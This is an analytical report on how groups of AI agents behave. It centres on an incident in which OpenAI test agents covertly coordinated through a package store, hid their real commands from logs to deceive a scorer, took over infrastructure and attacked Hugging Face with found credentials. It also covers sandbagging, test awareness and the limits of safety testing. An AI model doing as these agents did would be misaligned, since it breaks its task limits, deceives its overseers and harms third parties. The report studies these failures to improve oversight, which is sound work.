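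They should also mix models from different developers, because all of Anthropic's groups consisted of copies of one Claude model. Davidson and colleagues found that pairs of copies had 40% lower odds of any disagreement than mixed pairs. That may save time, but it also leaves shared mistakes unchallenged. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.48 with a copy of itself, partly because the grading software misread some of its conversations. When Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the conversation with Claude, the pair scored 0.86, higher than Gemini's 0.76 with its own copy. Mixing does not always help, though, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy than with each other.

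## What was known before and after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but hundreds of them found a way to exchange messages and carried out the attack together. Nobody had designed this group, fixed its configuration or chosen anything to compare it with, so investigators had to work out how it behaved from the traces it left.

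Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three researchers found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's own report, *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), also covers how the company detected the attack and responded.

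### From a note in May to a disclosure in July

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it must use to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The agents could install software from a shared internal store but had no direct access to the internet or to one another. They learned to use the store as a message board, leaving notes there for each other.

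| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, one left a note asking for a missing file, and others found such notes and added their own | – |
| 26 May | Used the store to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the board |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store during an ExploitGym test | An alert led responders to the board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
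| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the takeover, replaced the store and restarted testing |
| 8 July | Created new boards | – |
| 10–13 July | Found Hugging Face login credentials online and attacked the company | – |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert started an investigation that linked the agents to Hugging Face |
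| 21 July | – | OpenAI disclosed its agents' role |

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and gave no sign of a link to Hugging Face. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, ten days after the agents had found the credentials. By then Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports, but didn't know whose model was responsible. It took longer to establish how many agents were involved. People had previously believed there were one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

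### Counting the agents and their messages

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

| Group | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched in the tests | Tens of thousands | Under 4% |
| Agents that used the board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack began | 533 | Over 90% |

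The first row describes the risk from the whole set of tests, and the last describes what agents did once they had settled into the group. Both are useful, but quoting only the last figure would suggest that nearly any agent would join. That figure also counts agents that took part only briefly.

About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released publicly. The published reports don't give the number of agents OpenAI launched on each model, so these shares don't show that agents running on the research model were more likely to join.

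Counting messages is similarly difficult. The board contained about 1.2 million entries, but agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembling the files, the investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files. They classed 37,386 messages as information or ideas, 19,261 as questions or requests, 6,716 as results and 3,810 as coordination. The share of coordination is probably higher by Malone and Crowston's definition, since an answer that tells an agent what others have already finished also manages a dependency.

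The agents developed some organisation of their own. They posted holds and vetoes to protect shared work, and several took on coordinating roles. One agent with a large computing budget sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine (30%, 95% interval 15% to 49%) had received work that originated with it. The conventions sometimes failed, as when one agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

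Wijk and colleagues believe that the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. For example, an agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scoring software works. Some agents left scripts that sent this information to the board after their runs ended. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts. Still, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and nobody ran the same number of agents without a board. The investigators acknowledge that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

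### What the written reasoning shows

Within hours of creating the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They believed the scorer would read their traces and reject a flag obtained that way, so they did not rely on this method. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Their belief was still reasonable, because the public version of ExploitGym does penalise this shortcut, as a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* points out.

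To find out why agents turned to Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
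| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

According to the labels, about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Fortune (2026) had instead reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers to the benchmark, and OpenAI's technical report still emphasises the search for solutions. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because records of earlier attempts could contain both answers and clues about scoring. The investigators also had no time to check the labels carefully.

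One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is clear evidence that the agent used its peers' behaviour as a justification. The labels do not show how common this was, because they have no category for following others' example, which is a different motive from helping peers.

Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. This timing is consistent with the others imitating their peers, but also with each judging the discovery useful for its own tasks. The second explanation is plausible because copies of one model often make the same choice in laboratory tests. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by giving agents the same discovery with and without evidence that others were acting on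 it.

The reasoning also shows that many agents knew the attack was out of bounds. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, even though it had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's server. A search of all the traces found only three to six agents that considered reporting the activity to anyone outside the group, and none did.

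### What the records could not settle

The investigators had about 1,300 traces, many of them millions of tokens long. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, so that sample would exaggerate how many agents attacked. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 traces, some of them duplicates, from agents that had been in contact with the board. This second sample was much better, and the investigators estimate that it covers a little over 90% of activity on the board. But it left out agents that never found the board, so the investigators had no comparison group for measuring how the board changed behaviour.

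They could not create one afterwards, because OpenAI had locked the research model so that nobody could query it. They also could not observe how the attack would have developed if left alone, because a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators could not establish why they stopped.

Some traces were also partly false, because agents had developed ways to make the log show one command while they ran another, hoping to deceive the scorer. The investigators found this in at least 96 traces, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but their search missed at least one known case, and successful deception would be harder to notice.

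The investigators could not have read everything by hand in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private program and described the change as harmless diagnostics. The model's first analysis did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked again, another copy of the model suggested that the concern was perhaps overstated, because the other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. It was also one of the two models in the attack, so the LessWrong commenters reasonably object to using it as the analyst. A model from another developer would have been a useful check.

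The commenters also question the investigation's independence. OpenAI set the dates, limited the questions to seven and could remove confidential material. It excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. Wijk and colleagues say they stand by their conclusions, and that OpenAI invited them back twice with more data when they pointed out gaps. They also admit that wanting companies to allow future investigations influenced some drafting decisions. Their counts are therefore more useful than the absence of findings on matters they were not allowed to examine.

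### Could earlier tests have forecast it?

One explanation for the surprise is that nobody had measured how these agents behaved as a group. ExploitGym measures what one agent can do, and OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart. But OpenAI had reason to test them together, because it had trained models to collaborate through an official messaging tool. It now believes this training made them more likely to improvise their own channels. A group test could have given several agents a shared writable folder and tasks they could not solve, then recorded whether they used the folder to communicate. Few developers report group tests of any kind when they release a model.

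Another explanation, that monitoring was off, is only partly right. The Cooperative AI Foundation states that OpenAI deliberately disabled monitoring during the tests. OpenAI did run them without the filters that block dangerous requests, the instructions it uses in its products, or the second model that reviews risky actions, but its security monitoring still worked and produced alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Responders identified the message board in June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise what the communication between agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response.

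Other warnings were in records that nobody had yet analysed for this purpose. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from one of the research model's training runs. Unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. That rise is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the incident as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". So is the behaviour's return after the company replaced the store in July and erased the old messages. Agents were using a new board within about 20 hours of the first recorded run.

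A third possibility is that the behaviour appears only when thousands of agents run at once. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a board. With 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%.

With 100 agents, the chance is only 1%, so a small test would almost certainly miss the behavior. The real chance was probably higher for agents with impossible tasks. No model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI could have designed a much smaller test by choosing only unsolved tasks and giving agents plenty of time, since it found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

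Such a test would probably have shown agents setting up a board and sharing ways to cheat. It might also have shown them using other people's credentials, since agents in training had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. It would have been less likely to predict an attack by 700 agents, which depended on a few discoveries spreading through a large group. Cotra, one of the investigators, titled a personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

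The evidence best supports a mixture of the first two explanations. OpenAI had seen the board before the attack, but responders had no record of normal group behaviour and no test result with which to judge how serious it was. The warning signs did not depend on scale, although the size of the attack may well have.

### Whether safe agents make a safe group

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that many safety properties can hold for every agent in a group but not for the group itself. Agents that would each accept correction from a person might resist it as a group. A group may also be able to do something dangerous that no member could do alone. If the foundation is right, testing each agent separately cannot establish that the group is safe.

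The foundation's clearest example is a different incident, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had used Claude for espionage by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless and giving them to separate agents. A monitor that examined each task separately could miss their overall purpose. The foundation also cites a study by Shen and colleagues, in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model working alone.

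The Hugging Face attack supports the part of the argument about capabilities. The scripts agents left behind gave the group information about the scorer that no lone agent could have obtained, and some agents might not have got into Hugging Face without methods others had posted.

It is weaker evidence that safe agents become unsafe together. The foundation points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Such agents may have been unusually receptive to suggestions from others, which could also explain why none of them reported the attack. The high share of unsolved tasks on the board is consistent with this caveat, because it suggests that most of the group were stuck. The agents also openly discussed cheating and actions outside the task in their individual traces, so a reviewer could have seen that something was wrong without studying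 the group.

After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how often an agent attacks infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the software and instructions from OpenAI's coding product reduced the rate to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the traces it tried. These results are valuable, but they concern individual agents. If one agent in a large group still finds a way to cheat and posts it, they do not show how many others will use it. To measure that, developers would have to give safeguarded agents a board on which a peer has already posted such a method.

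## Why measurement lags behind deployment

Like OpenAI, other developers knew little about how their agents behave as a group. Developers of widely used agents publish few safety results of any kind, and their published tests of agent teams mostly measure how well a team performs a task. The largest public record of agents interacting outside a laboratory comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. That record omits the agents' models and instructions, which researchers would need to explain the agents' behavior.

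### What developers disclose about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025. Annotators looked for 45 pieces of public information about each agent, such as which model it runs on, how a user can stop it and who has tested its safety. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries.

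The gaps were concentrated in safety, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty. If the total of 227 empty entries includes these, only 92 of the other 1,110 entries (8%) were empty. Developers describe their products fairly fully but say much less about how they tested them.

| Type of product | Products | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
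| Agents that operate a browser or device | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Platforms for building business agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The annotators found no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 products, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four products had their own system card, the document in which a developer reports the tests it ran before a release. Tests of the underlying model can't substitute for tests of the product, because they don't cover the tools, memory and permissions that the product adds.

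Six products are the best equipped to deal with unfamiliar agents because they support the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard way for separately built agents to exchange requests. All six are business platforms, the type of product with the most missing safety information.

An empty entry doesn't prove that a developer ran no tests, because Staufer and colleagues used only public information. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies provided substantive comments. They also excluded coding-only products and agents that companies use internally. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, had already found that developers shared plenty of information about what their agents could do but little about safety. The two indexes used different criteria for including products, so comparing them cannot show whether disclosure has improved.

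### What usage data can and cannot show

Companies that host models can observe agents in use directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which connects other companies' software to its models. It also uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the company can follow whole sessions.

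In the first sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements, and Anthropic's checks found that it had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls involving a person is probably below 73%.

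The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. Experienced users let Claude act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that they were still supervising it, but in a different way.

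None of these figures measures coordination. Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests from a customer belong to the same session, and it can't see how customers arrange their agents. If a customer runs an orchestrator and five workers, the sample might include a single tool call from one worker and nothing from the other agents. Even turn length can mislead, because agents that divide the work may finish sooner and so could appear less autonomous than one agent doing the same job.

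Meanwhile, agent use has grown quickly. A later Anthropic report, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

### Group tests in system cards

On 26 August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation said that system cards contained only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation: basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, the simulation in which agents run competing businesses.

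This count is too low. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 has a section on multi-agent search, and its card for Opus 4.6 reports that a team of agents scored 86.57% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. (The original score was 86.81%, but the team had solved 11 problems in unintended ways, and only 8 of its answers were still correct when Anthropic reran those problems.) The count may also have changed since August, because Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 six days after the foundation's statement.

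The foundation's wider complaint, that evaluations neglect how groups tend to behave, is better supported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists team versions of two benchmarks, BrowseComp and ProgramBench, under capabilities. These tests can show whether a team solves more problems, but they don't measure how often its members would collude or follow a peer's bad example. Vending-Bench Arena comes closer to measuring such behaviour because agents choose how to treat their rivals, but TechRepublic rightly cautions that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to a live business.

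The Opus 5 card also reports that monitoring of real use inside Anthropic found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. This rate is hard to apply to a team of agents. If 80 agents each produced 125 responses, a rate of exactly 0.01% would average one attempt per run. About 63% of runs would contain an attempt if the attempts were independent, but most runs would contain none if the attempts clustered in a few unusual runs. To tell which is closer to the truth, a developer would need to know the share of runs that contain an attempt.

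### Moltbook: 90,704 agents in the open

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that more than 1.5 million agents registered within weeks of the site's launch. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) analyses a public archive of Moltbook from 28 January to 20 February 2026, which contains 2.73 million interactions among 90,704 active agents, far more than any controlled study.

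To look for roles, Yee and Koh built a network of who replied to or mentioned whom. They calculated five measures of each agent's position, such as how many others contacted it and how often it connected otherwise separate agents. An algorithm then grouped agents with similar values into six clusters. The largest cluster consisted of barely active agents and contained 93.5% of all agents (84,822), while the three smallest clusters together contained 78.

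The clusters look very distinct on a measure called the silhouette score. For each agent, this is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance from members of its own cluster and b its average distance from the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the agent clearly belongs where the algorithm put it. The average was 0.91, but as Yee and Koh acknowledge, the inactive cluster raises it. If the inactive agents each scored 0.95, all the others would need to average only about 0.4 to produce the same result. A second algorithm also produced noticeably different groups. The archive therefore shows that a few agents were much more active than the rest, which falls short of showing six distinct roles.

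### Repeated phrases and shared habits

Yee and Koh next measured how information spread. They counted a phrase of two to five words as spreading if at least two agents used it, and treated its first appearance as the source. They found 10,323 cascades, or chains of reuse, with more than 8.5 million adoptions. That is about three adoptions for every interaction in the archive, so many posts must have counted towards several cascades.

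The sizes of the larger cascades followed a power law with an exponent of 2.57. Each doubling of size made cascades about three times rarer (2^1.57 ≈ 3), so very large cascades were uncommon but much more frequent than under a bell curve.

To test whether repetition persuades agents, the researchers estimated the odds that an agent would adopt a phrase after x exposures:

log-odds = −4.88 + 0.328x − 0.0074x².

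If x is a simple count, the probability rises from 0.8% with no exposures to 8.8% after 10 and peaks at about 22% after 22 exposures. But their other model, of the time until adoption, found that each additional exposure reduced the rate of adoption by 47%. After 10 exposures, the rate would be about 0.2% of its starting level. Yee and Koh describe both results as signs that repetition has diminishing effects, although one model predicts a large increase over the first 10 exposures and the other a steep fall. Selection might explain part of the conflict, because the agents most inclined to use a phrase may do so early, leaving the reluctant ones to accumulate exposures.

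Neither model shows that agents copied each other. Agents running on the same model often choose the same words independently, as 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents did when they named their code branches. Spam could also create repetition. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that the archive contains raw posts and that earlier datasets had not systematically filtered out spam.

### Did the agents solve problems together?

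Out of 60,045 technical discussions, Yee and Koh identified 164 as collaborative. Each of these had at least three agents, five comments and one technical keyword, and lasted at least 30 minutes. The researchers scored each discussion with the formula

quality = 0.30 × code + 0.30 × comment quality + 0.20 × tests + 0.20 × valid syntax.

Of the 164 discussions, 11 (6.7%) scored at least 0.5, the threshold for success. Nobody checked whether the agents had solved the problem they were discussing. Since three of the four components concern code, a discussion that found the right answer in words alone could score at most 0.30 and would count as a failure. Comment quality was measured by comment length and an automatic score for positive or negative language, neither of which shows that the advice was correct.

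The comparison with single agents has similar problems. The researchers compared each collaborative discussion with the average score of up to five single-participant threads from the same community with a similar number of comments. The collaborative discussions scored lower by 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d = −0.88), and a gap of 0.8 or more conventionally counts as large.

Yee and Koh say that they used a two-sample test, but the published value fits a paired one:

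t / √n = −11.21 / √164 ≈ −0.88.

For two separate groups of 164, the same t would give a d of about −1.24. The reported p-value also fits a paired test. The gap of 0.88 is therefore probably measured against the variation in the differences between matched discussions, which would mean it isn't directly comparable with an ordinary Cohen's d.

Whatever the formula, the result doesn't measure how much coordination itself reduces performance. The matched threads were about different problems, and Yee and Koh accept that the collaborative ones were probably harder. An agent may also post finished code on its own but start a discussion when it is stuck. In the laboratory studies, the single agent and the team received the same task. Successful discussions had more participants (21.0 on average, against 9.4), but this is also ambiguous, because somebody is more likely to post code in a larger discussion.

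*Governance by Design* (2026) cites a 6.7% success rate on Moltbook, which it attributes to Yee and Sharma. It treats this rate as statistically detectable coordination and suggests that a rate above 50% would indicate robust cooperation. The scoring method supports neither claim. *Interaction Theater* (2026) offers better evidence about coordination on the site. It finds that most comments shared no vocabulary with the post they answered, and concludes that the agents were mainly producing text in parallel. Counting messages would have greatly overstated how much the agents engaged with each other.

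### Unknown instructions and unseen people

The archive doesn't record which model each agent used, a limitation that Yee and Koh discuss at length. Nobody knows the agents' instructions or how much their owners directed them, which is at least as important but missing from Yee and Koh's list of limitations. An owner can dictate an individual post or tell an agent to promote a product. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* also notes continuing disputes about whether some accounts are people.

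Some of the most prominent accounts seem to have served their owners' purposes. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks accounts by how often they connected other agents. The top account promoted a fashion and culture publication, and the third presented itself as that publication's editor. Another central account offered to help agents launch cryptocurrency tokens. A network analysis might classify all three as hubs that emerged from the agents' interactions, even though marketing could explain their positions just as well.

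Moltbook is useful for showing what can happen on an open site and for developing ways to process large records, but it can't provide a coordination baseline because nobody knows which configurations produced the agents' behaviour.

### Models change before studies finish

For researchers who control the configuration, the problem is that it soon goes out of date. Kim and colleagues lost access to Claude Sonnet 3.7 partway through their study. Anthropic published its tests of agents as peers, including results for Mythos 5, on 13 August 2026 and issued the system card for Mythos 5.1 19 days later. Products also change quickly. By the time Staufer and colleagues published their index in February 2026, public attention had turned to Moltbook and OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents, which had gained prominence after the index's cutoff date.

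Old results still have some value because some patterns may persist across models. But groups of agents running on newer models have behaved differently on several tests, so someone has to repeat the measurements to find out which patterns persisted. Journals and funders tend to value new findings more than this repeat work.

### Counting the configurations

Each repetition is expensive because there are so many configurations to test. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, studied seven group sizes, from 8 to 512 agents, with seven communication structures and four benchmarks. They repeated each configuration five times. If they ran every combination, one model with one prompt required

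7 × 7 × 4 × 5 = 980 runs.

Testing five models with three sets of instructions each would take 14,700. Five repetitions are also too few to detect most differences. With the 93 runs per configuration needed to distinguish success rates of 70% and 50% reliably, the total would be

7 × 7 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 93 = 273,420 runs.

Destefanis and Aste paid up to about $4.30 for the output of one eight-agent run. At that price, the full set would cost nearly $1.2 million, and most of these groups would have more than eight agents.

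Researchers can avoid testing every combination by varying several factors at once and estimating the average effect of each. This works well if each factor has the same effect regardless of the others, but often it doesn't. Requiring shared files reduced token use on one of Destefanis and Aste's two tasks and increased it on the other, so the average effect would have been a poor guide for either task.

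### Laboratory groups and deployed groups

The largest groups of agents outside the laboratory are larger than any that researchers have tested under controlled conditions. Destefanis and Aste tested up to 16 agents, Anthropic's game experiment used up to 80, Dochkina tested up to 256, and Venkatesh and Cui tested up to 512. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

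Comparing headcounts exaggerates the difference, though, because most of OpenAI's agents never contacted each other. About 1,200 used the message board, a little over twice the 512 in the largest controlled groups. A group of 1,200 has about 1.4 million possible sender-recipient pairs, compared with 262,000 for a group of 512. This gap is significant, but a laboratory with enough money could close it.

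Group size may also change how agents work together. Venkatesh and Cui found that as groups grew, agents divided tasks and contradicted each other more, but merging of their results did not keep pace. This finding is hard to attribute to size alone because the researchers also gave larger groups more work.

The small number of agents in laboratory studies may not be a problem for understanding many companies' systems. A 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, cited by Anthropic, found that agents in production tended to be simple and supervised by people. A study of three or four agents could represent such systems well if it used similar tasks and instructions, but outsiders rarely know which tasks and instructions companies use.

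### Private logs and weak incentives

Lack of access to logs is probably the most important obstacle to measurement. A company that records its agents' work gets repeated measurements of current models, at the scale it uses, without paying for extra runs. Outsiders must pay for every run and guess which configurations matter.

Often no single company has the whole record. Staufer and colleagues use HubSpot's Breeze as an example. HubSpot provides the platform, its business customers configure the agents, and OpenAI supplies the model. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and its customers can't inspect the model. Privacy limits access further. Anthropic had Claude classify the tool calls in its study, and its researchers could not read the underlying data. Privacy is a good reason to protect the logs, but protecting them also makes errors in the published figures harder to find.

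Developers also have little to gain from publishing safety results, though they do publish what their customers ask for. Staufer and colleagues found documented compliance standards, such as security certifications, for 25 of the 30 products, but published results from internal safety tests for only 5. They found results on capability benchmarks, which can help sell a product, for 9.

Unfavourable results can also attract bad publicity, which developers can avoid by not publishing them. TechRepublic, for example, presented the behaviour of Opus 5 in a simulated vending business as a warning to companies that plan to let agents make more decisions. Nobody has measured how much the risk of bad publicity affects disclosure, and some companies publish awkward findings anyway. Still, what developers disclose is easier to explain by commercial incentives than by an inability to run tests. Those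 incentives may change where the law requires disclosure.

### Is private measurement ahead?

Companies may know more than the public record shows. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, so it could count messages between subagents and compare the counts across model releases. It based its published experiment with incompatible orders on behaviour it had already seen in real use. Other developers may have similar records that they never mention.

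But developers have not always analysed the logs they hold. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was still very uncertain about what interaction between agents looks like at scale. OpenAI's training records contained evidence of growing unauthorised communication, but the company did not analyse it until after the attack. The large developers are probably well ahead of outsiders in data, but less clearly ahead in understanding how groups of agents behave.

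Forecasts would fairly test whether developers' private telemetry is ahead of published work. Before releasing a model, a developer could submit predictions for 20 configurations to an independent body, including the success rate, the number of messages per run and how often agents would act outside their task. Outside researchers would predict the same results using only published work. After three months, the independent body would compare both sets of predictions with the logs. If private telemetry is ahead, the developer's predictions should be clearly more accurate.

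Auditors could also look backwards after an incident, checking whether any internal document written beforehand had described the behaviour and how common it was.

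## What data high-stakes deployment would need

A company that lets AI agents pay suppliers or change patients' records has more to lose from not knowing how they behave as a group than one that lets them sort meeting notes. The argument for requiring predictive data before such high-stakes uses has three premises: some harm can't be undone, tests of single agents don't show how a group will behave, and monitoring after release may catch a problem too late. If all three are true, a developer needs a reliable forecast of the group's behaviour before anyone depends on the agents.

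### Where the argument holds

Whether an action can be undone depends more on the particular action than on the product as a whole. A team can undo a bad change to a program but can't recall leaked medical records. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a group of agents that takes 10,000 actions would take 80 irreversible ones. Developers can make some irreversible actions reversible, for example by holding each payment for a day before the bank sends it.

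The evidence about groups is good, but single-agent tests are still useful. Most models that solved Anthropic's hidden-profile problem alone failed it in groups, and the 45% rule for choosing teams failed when Yang and Shi applied it to customer service. But an agent that exceeds its authority when working alone will probably also do so in a group. Single-agent tests can reveal this tendency, though not how often a group will act on it. The Cooperative AI Foundation also points out that failures could spread without messages, because agents that share a website or code repository may all react badly to the same feature of it.

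Whether monitoring comes too late depends on how quickly someone can stop the agents. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. An alert came after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In two and a half hours, 100 agents that each act every ten seconds would take 90,000 actions. Automatic blocking can be much faster. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but it had not applied all of them to the agents it was testing.

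The argument is therefore strong for groups that can quickly do something irreversible. For other groups, a monitored release may be enough.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose a developer tests agents in 3,000 independent runs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3,000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%.

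When a system has had no failures in testing, the rule of three approximates the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate as 3 divided by the number of runs. So 3,000 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,000, or ten failures a day for a system that completes 10,000 runs a day.

The result is weaker if the runs came from 100 teams of 30 agents, with each agent's work counted as one run. Teammates share messages and files, so they tend to fail together. The within-team correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if one agent's failure reveals nothing about its teammates and 1 if a team's agents always fail or succeed together. For teams of m agents, the effective number of independent runs is

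3,000 / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With ρ at 0.2, this is 3,000 / 6.8, or about 441, and the upper bound rises to about 0.7%.

| Within-team correlation | Effective number of runs | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 1,224 | 0.24% |
| 0.2 | 441 | 0.68% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

The intermediate figures are approximate because the exact bound depends on how failures cluster. The beta-binomial, a common model in which some teams are more prone to failure than others, gives a bound of about 0.33% for a correlation of 0.2. A developer can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures. They would have to use near misses or results from a similar system.

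If one agent's mistake is enough to cause serious harm, the developer should count teams instead of agents when estimating the failure rate. Testing a hundred teams without a failure shows only that fewer than about 3% of teams will have one, however correlated the agents' mistakes are within each team.

### When real use differs from the test

These bounds apply only to the conditions the developer tested. Suppose 1% of real tasks are impossible, the test included no impossible tasks, and agents exceed their authority on half of the impossible tasks they meet. The real failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the bound from 3,000 independent clean runs, and more runs of the same test would not reveal these failures. The concern is realistic because tasks that no model had solved dominated the discussion on the message board before the Hugging Face attack.

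Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. If agents recognised tests at that rate and behaved perfectly whenever they did, only 1,767 of the 3,000 runs would be informative, and the bound would rise from 0.10% to 0.17%. If they recognised 99% of tests, only 30 runs would be informative, and the bound would be 9.5%. These calculations are pessimistic because recognising a test doesn't necessarily change an agent's behaviour. But they also assume that agents are equally likely to recognise dangerous and harmless tasks as tests. If dangerous tasks are easier to recognise, the results would be even less informative.

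OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform and avoid detection when OpenAI told it to. The model can therefore mislead evaluators, though OpenAI has not reported that it does so unprompted.

### Forecasts from replayed conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested a way to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. The method could answer the objection that laboratory tests predict real behaviour too poorly to justify waiting for predictive data, but it was tested only on individual models. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last response and had a new model write another. They used the rate at which the new model misbehaved as the forecast, then measured the same rate in real conversations after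 release.

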